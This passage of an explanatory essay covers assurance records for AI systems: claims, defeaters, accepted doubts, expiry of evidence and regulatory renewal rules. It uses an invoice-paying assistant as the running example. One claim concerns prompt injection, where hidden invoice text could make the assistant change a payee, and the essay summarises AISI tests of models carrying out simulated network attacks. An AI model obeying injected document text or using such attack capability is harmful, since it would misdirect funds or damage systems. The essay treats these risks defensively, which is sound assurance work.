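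The record should also list open objections, or defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a double payment in the case of R4. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, suppose the testers validated their scoring script on last year's invoices, and the company has since changed how it handles tax. The script may now score invoices with tax incorrectly, so a good result is weaker evidence than it appears. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false, to find defeaters that the system's supporters would overlook.

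Nobody can remove every doubt, but Bloomfield and Rushby accept those that remain if people have identified and examined them and made a conscious decision about each. The company should therefore state who accepted each doubt and why. For example, it could write, "We have not tested a bank outage longer than a day, and the finance director accepts this because staff can pay by hand." Others can examine and challenge that decision, which they couldn't do with a general warning that no test is perfect.

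Approval can also depend on a safeguard. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of assurance for safeguards: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have measured how well it works, and an independent party has verified those tests. If preventing a severe or irreversible harm depends on the safeguard, it must reach at least the third level. A limited launch must also block the pathway to harm, not just reduce the number of people exposed. Letting a faulty refund agent handle only 5% of tickets reduces the total loss but doesn't protect the customers in that 5%.

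### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Sometimes a developer has to decide before an important claim about its model is resolved. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

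In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that the company had paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. By the launch in September, OpenAI had rated the model Critical and said it would restrict requests that lead to advanced attacks, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

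In these cases, the developers acted as if the model had a dangerous ability while the question was unresolved. This makes sense if wrongly assuming the ability is absent would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards can also do harm, since they may block legitimate security researchers. But if, for example, there is a 5% chance that the ability exists, and leaving it unguarded would do 100 times as much harm as the safeguards, then the expected harm without safeguards is five times the harm they do.

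The status should stay "unresolved" even when the developer takes precautions as if the model had the ability. Otherwise people may later cite those precautions as proof that it did, or compare two models with the same designation as if the evidence for both were equally strong.

An outside assessor may be unable to reach a conclusion because the developer withholds information. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, have a separate rating for this. In their prototype, the assessor interviews everyone from company leaders to affected people, examines data and code, and scores both the development process and its results. The whole system then gets one of four ratings:

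1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system doesn't meet baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but evidence of best practice is lacking.
4. It meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

The first rating keeps an assessor from filling gaps with guesses and shows the reader why there is no verdict. But a developer with a poor system could refuse access to avoid the second rating, so a buyer should treat the first as at least as serious an obstacle. Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance system and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence, and haven't shown that the ratings improve systems or predict failures.

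### The finished record

Before the final tests of the invoice assistant, the engineers repaired the double-payment fault found in R4. The repair changed the payment server, so the earlier proof of R1 no longer covered the code in use. The engineers also corrected the formula for R1, which now requires an approval for the exact amount. They then repeated the proof and the exact tests on the new version.

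| Claim | Status | Evidence | Scope | Assumptions and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: human approval above 5,000 euros | Supported | Proof and exact tests | Payment server 2.5 | All amounts are in euros, and no other program can release money |
| R2: at most 1% wrong amounts | Supported | One error in 473 random invoices, with one allowed in advance | Assistant 3.1, the 400 named suppliers | The mix of PDFs and scans stays similar |
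| R3: invoice text cannot change the payee | Unresolved | No success in 6,000 attempts over 120 hours | Assistant 3.1 | Testers found only four of six planted weaknesses |
| R4: records agree | Refuted | Three failures in 60 runs, traced to late replies from the ledger | Payment server 2.4 | None: the testers reproduced the fault |
| R4, after repair | Supported | No disagreement in 300 fresh runs | Payment server 2.5, five listed faults | Other faults may exist |

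The 300 runs consist of 60 new invoices under each of five forced faults, including late and lost replies from the ledger. The company listed the faults before the retest, so it didn't narrow the claim to those the system survived. The refuted result stays in the record beside the new one.

R4 and R3 both have untested cases, but the company can reasonably treat them differently. For R4, the engineers have found and repaired the cause of the double payments. Any other duplicate would go to a known supplier, who can return it, and staff compare the bank statement with the ledger every day. The finance director accepts the remaining doubt. For R3, hidden text might still make the assistant select the wrong supplier. An attacker would look for exactly the case the testers missed, and the company might not get the money back.

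The company therefore cannot launch the assistant as designed, but it may launch a restricted version in which a clerk selects the supplier for every payment and the assistant's account cannot set or change the payee. Testers tried to do both from that account, and the server rejected every attempt. A separate team has repeated the test. The 300 runs for R4 also used this version. Invoice text can no longer change the payee through the assistant, but a clerk can still make a mistake or believe an ordinary forged invoice. If each selection takes 20 seconds, a clerk will spend about 67 minutes a day on 200 invoices.

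The approval covers euro invoices from the 400 suppliers, up to 200 a day, for 90 days. The finance director, who neither built nor tested the system, signs it. R3 remains unresolved, because the restriction avoids the danger without showing that the assistant can resist it. R1 still permits split payments, so the company should write and test a new requirement if it wants to prevent them.

### Do buyers and regulators need a yes or no?

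A buyer comparing five products may not have time to read five lists of conditions, and a regulator eventually has to allow a system or refuse it. Vendors can also protect themselves by attaching so many conditions to a claim that almost no failure would contradict it.

A company can answer yes or no only if the question is specific, such as "May we use the restricted version of the invoice assistant for these 400 suppliers for 90 days?" "Is the invoice assistant safe?" is too vague. The company can put the answer in the first line of its record, with the main restrictions beside it, and give the reasons in the rest.

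Hsu and colleagues propose a short summary that gives a level of assurance for each of four aspects of an agent: its autonomy, the setting it works in, its permitted actions and its controls. Level 1 rests on the institution's own documents, level 2 on its own tests and level 3 on tests by an independent assessor. The headline level is the lowest of the four, so independent tests of three aspects can't make up for a fourth that nobody tested. An agent with levels 3, 3, 3 and 1 gets the same headline as one with four 1s, so the summary also shows the separate levels. The institution can't issue the summary if any minimum safety condition isn't met, however good the average performance is.

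Software can enforce some of the conditions, so users don't have to remember them. In another of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a bank's agent may investigate problem payments but not move money. Its digital credential links to its approved scope, so the payments platform can check what the agent may do. If the agent tries to transfer funds, the bank's controls block the request. The invoice company's server can likewise reject suppliers outside the 400. A condition about the share of paper scans needs monitoring instead. If nobody can enforce or monitor a condition, a buyer should treat the claim that depends on it as unresolved.

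These proposals don't fully answer the objection. Hsu and colleagues' paper is a working draft, and they have not yet tested whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same way. Some conditions may also be so restrictive that the approved use has little value. For example, if the invoice company can't spare a clerk for 67 minutes a day, it can't use the system for now.

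## When a qualification expires

The restricted invoice assistant is approved for 90 days. After that, the test results may no longer apply to the system the company runs or the invoices it receives.

### Why evidence ages

A qualification expires most obviously when the configured system changes. For example, the vendor replaces the language model, an engineer rewrites a prompt or adds a tool, or someone imports new entries into the supplier register.

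The way people use the system can also drift. For example, a large supplier might go back to paper, or staff might start forwarding credit notes because the assistant seems to handle them. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists missing controls for drift among the common pitfalls in audits by TÜV Austria, a certification company.

A qualification can also expire because attackers improve. The log for R3 records only what a few people could do in 120 hours with the methods they knew. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that new attacks and better scaffolding can make safeguards out of date even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

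Testers also learn to get more out of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six hacking tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of the tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

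Better methods of this kind undermine only claims that a system can't do something. A new prompt doesn't weaken the evidence that the assistant can read invoices with the old prompt.

### The short life of an inability claim

One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from looking around the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Until April 2026, an evaluator could have written that no AI model had done so. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported the first completions, and the May results followed within weeks.

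| Model | Reported | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

(A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.)

The evidence for the inability claim was weak to begin with. Ten failed attempts by Opus 4.6 are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The models also kept getting further as AISI raised the token budget to its limit of 100 million, so a larger budget might have changed the result for an old model.

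The difference between three and six completions is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint's results on AISI's other network range are better evidence, because it completed that range in three of ten attempts and no model had completed it before.

The results don't let AISI confirm or reject the narrower claim that Mythos Preview can't attack a well-defended system. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

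Could the evaluator have predicted how long the claim would last? AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take experts. If this length doubles every D months, a claim about tasks k times as long lasts about

D × log₂ k months.

Reaching tasks four times as long takes two doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, which gives the claim 16 months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which gives just over nine. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI warns that such a trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so the expiry date should fall well before the date this calculation gives.

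### Dates, events and dependencies

Three things can trigger an expiry or a new review.

| Trigger | Example for the invoice assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The approval ends after 90 days | Anything that goes wrong before the date |
| Event | The system pays an invoice twice, or news arrives of an attack on a similar assistant | Problems that nobody notices or reports |
| Change in a declared dependency | The vendor releases a new language model | Changes in the outside world, and dependencies that nobody declared |

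A date is the only one of the three that works when nobody has noticed anything, but it can be slow. If an unnoticed change is equally likely to happen on any day, a review every 90 days finds it after 45 days on average, by which time the assistant has processed another 9,000 invoices.

The claim that no AI model can finish the 32-step attack could become false without any change to Opus 4.6, so declaring a dependency on that model would have been useless. A yearly review might have come months too late. The evaluator needed an event trigger, such as the release of any leading new model.

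R-BED uses all three triggers. The 30-day pilot of its refund agent ends early if an over-limit refund goes through, if a monitoring drill fails, or if the version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service changes.

### R-BED's Evidence Validity Register

The register is a list of evidence with the conditions under which each item remains valid. Srivastava proposes the following procedure:

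1. Pin the configuration. Each entry names the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and other components that the testers used, as well as the test conditions and the date.
2. Declare the dependencies. The entry lists the components that could affect the result and rates each one as critical, relevant or peripheral.
3. Set a review date and, if necessary, a hard expiry date. The approval can't last beyond the hard expiry of any evidence it relies on.
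4. When something changes, record which component it was and whether the change was a patch, minor or major.
5. Look up the effect in a table.
6. Update the claims. If the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim reverts to unresolved. If the approval relied on that evidence, the person who gave it has to review it.

These are the default effects:

| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
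|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | None | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | None | None | Review |

"None" means someone only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Under "retest", the evidence can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but it can't support a new decision or a wider use until someone repeats the test. "Invalid" evidence no longer supports the claim.

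If an entry has no declared dependencies, any change larger than a patch puts it under "retest", because nobody can show that the change left it unaffected.

The results depend on how accurate the declarations are. In Srivastava's example, a major change of model invalidates the evidence that the server blocks over-limit refunds, because the entry rates the model as critical. That rating seems too strict, since the claim is that the server blocks these refunds whatever the model produces, and the testers forced the attempts themselves. Srivastava describes the declarations as illustrative assumptions.

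The register also doesn't add up small changes, which is an acknowledged gap. Suppose the assistant misreads 0.5% of invoices, and each of ten prompt patches adds 0.06 percentage points. The error rate is then 1.1%, which violates R2. If the entry rates the prompt as relevant, the table gives "none" all ten times. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on accumulated changes. The company could count every fifth patch since the last test as a major change, which would force a retest when the error rate reached 0.8%.

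### The invoice assistant gets a new model

Suppose the vendor replaces the language model with a new generation halfway through the 90 days, and the company leaves everything else alone. This is a major change to one component. The company applies the table to its finished record:

| Claim | Dependence on the language model | Effect | Status after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: human approval above 5,000 euros | Peripheral | Review | Supported |
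| R2: at most 1% wrong amounts | Critical | Invalid | Unresolved |
| R3: invoice text cannot change the payee | Critical | Invalid | Unresolved, as before |
| R4: records agree | Relevant | Retest | Supported until the retest deadline |

The proof of R1 holds whatever the model does, as long as all amounts are in euros. If the assistant fills in the currency, a new model might fill it in differently, so the company rates the dependence as peripheral rather than zero. An engineer sends the server a payment order in dollars, confirms that the server refuses it, and closes the review.

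The result for R2, one error in 473 invoices, was for the old model, so the testers draw 473 new invoices and again allow one error. If a person needs a minute to establish each correct amount, this takes about eight hours. Rerunning the old sample takes little work and is a useful first check. It is also a fair test if nobody used those invoices to adjust the prompt or choose the model, but the invoices come from an earlier period.

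R3 was unresolved before the upgrade and remains so. The 6,000 failed attacks are no longer evidence about the current assistant. The testers can replay them in minutes, and any success would refute R3 for the new model. If all of them fail, the testers still need to run a new search, because the attacks were designed for the old model.

The approval doesn't rely on R3, though, because the server rules that protect the payee don't depend on the model. The testers can confirm in a few minutes that the server still enforces them.

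For R4, the payment server hasn't changed, but the new model might draft two payments for one invoice, so the testers repeat the 300 runs. Until the deadline, the old evidence can support payments to the 400 approved suppliers, but not extending them to 600.

Because R2 is now unresolved, the finance director has to review the approval. The old model should stay in service while the testers try the new one on a copy of the system. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old model, clerks can enter the amounts by hand until the R2 test is finished.

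### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act limits how long a certificate from a notified body, which is an independent assessor, stays valid. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, the limit is five years for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I) and four years for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit assessment (Annex III). The provider can extend the certificate only after a new assessment. The notified body can suspend, withdraw or restrict it earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct this in time.

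These limits apply only to certificates. According to Buscemi and colleagues, some providers can instead show compliance through their own internal procedure. These providers have no certificate to expire, so the rule about changes and the duty to monitor the system matter more.

Article 43 requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", according to myctrl.tools' copy of the provision, *Article 43.4*. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page says that a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, counts as substantial, and so does a new intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count.

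None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to standards and national assessment bodies not being ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for Annex I systems is now 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The invoice assistant would probably fall outside both annexes.

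The US FDA can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

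The invoice company could copy this idea. Its plan might allow any new model from the same vendor to go live if it makes at most one error on 473 fresh invoices and there is no disagreement in 300 R4 runs. The plan would also have to limit the number of attempts.

Banks have an older tradition of this kind. US supervisors expect banks to validate models before use, monitor them and document decisions about changes. But Srivastava notes that the revised guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a bank's version of the invoice assistant.

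Some frontier model developers have set their own intervals for retesting. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, to allow for better ways of using a model. The October 2024 version extended the three months to six. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). Both companies have since revised these documents, so the figures are historical.

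A longer interval may allow more careful tests, but outsiders need to know why it changed. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives developers some reason to keep to an interval they have promised, but also a reason to make the promise vague.

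*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes building renewal into the safety case. Developers would link the claims in the case to measured indicators, and software would flag the affected parts of the argument when an indicator crosses its threshold or the AI system changes. People would then revise the case.

Whether an indicator gives early warning depends heavily on its threshold. For the claim that no model can finish the 32-step attack, a natural indicator is the average number of steps completed. A threshold of 20 would have given no warning, because the average jumped from 16 to 22 in the same test that produced the first complete attacks. A threshold of 12 would have flagged the claim while the best model was still averaging 16.

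### Objections to expiry dates

The search for R3 took 120 hours and cost 9,000 euros, so repeating it at renewal for four new models a year would cost 36,000 euros. To avoid that expense, a company might stay on an old model with known weaknesses, which would not be much safer. The best way to limit the cost is to make the approval depend on the model as little as possible. The restricted version can keep running without a new R3 search because the server protects the payee. With the register, the company also avoids repeating every test after every change. Srivastava accepts that nobody has measured at scale how much effort the records themselves take.

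Expiry dates can also look arbitrary. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90, 180 or 365 days for an approval, depending on the consequences and the state of the evidence, and says that these are illustrative defaults with no empirical basis. A company can do a little better with a rough calculation. Let C be the cost of a retest, r the daily chance that an unnoticed problem begins, and L the daily loss until someone finds it. If the company retests every T days and each retest finds any problem, the average cost per day is about

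C/T + rLT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2C/(rL)).

Suppose a retest of R2 costs 400 euros, and about once a year an unnoticed problem begins that adds two wrong amounts a day, at 25 euros each. The best retest interval is then about 76 days, which costs 10.47 euros a day. The exact date hardly matters, since an interval of 90 days costs 10.61 euros a day, but 180 days costs 14.55. The inputs are guesses, but an error of a factor of two in any one of them changes the best interval by only about 40%. The calculation isn't suitable for rare disasters, where the loss is enormous and the frequency is unknown.

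A more worrying objection is that renewal becomes a formality. After three uneventful renewals, the finance director may sign the fourth without reading it, and the expiry date then falsely reassures outsiders. Rules can make this harder. An extension under the AI Act requires a new assessment, and R-BED doesn't let an approval outlast its evidence, so a signature isn't enough under either. People will still feel pressure to sign on Friday if payments would otherwise stop on Monday, so the testers should start several weeks early. The company could also occasionally put an expired test result in the file to check whether the director notices.

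The hardest problem is a supplier who changes the model without telling anyone, because the register only works if someone enters the change. A model's name doesn't reliably show which version was tested. Epoch AI says people judged Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 partly because some benchmark results came from an early version with the same name.

The company should therefore ask in the contract for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It can also run the same 50 stored invoices through the assistant every day and compare the amounts with earlier results. If a new model reads 5% of invoices differently, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will differ. Random variation will also cause some differences, but those tend to come and go, while a changed model will usually give the same new answer on the same invoice every day. A difference that persists for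 three days is a good reason to call the vendor and retest R2.
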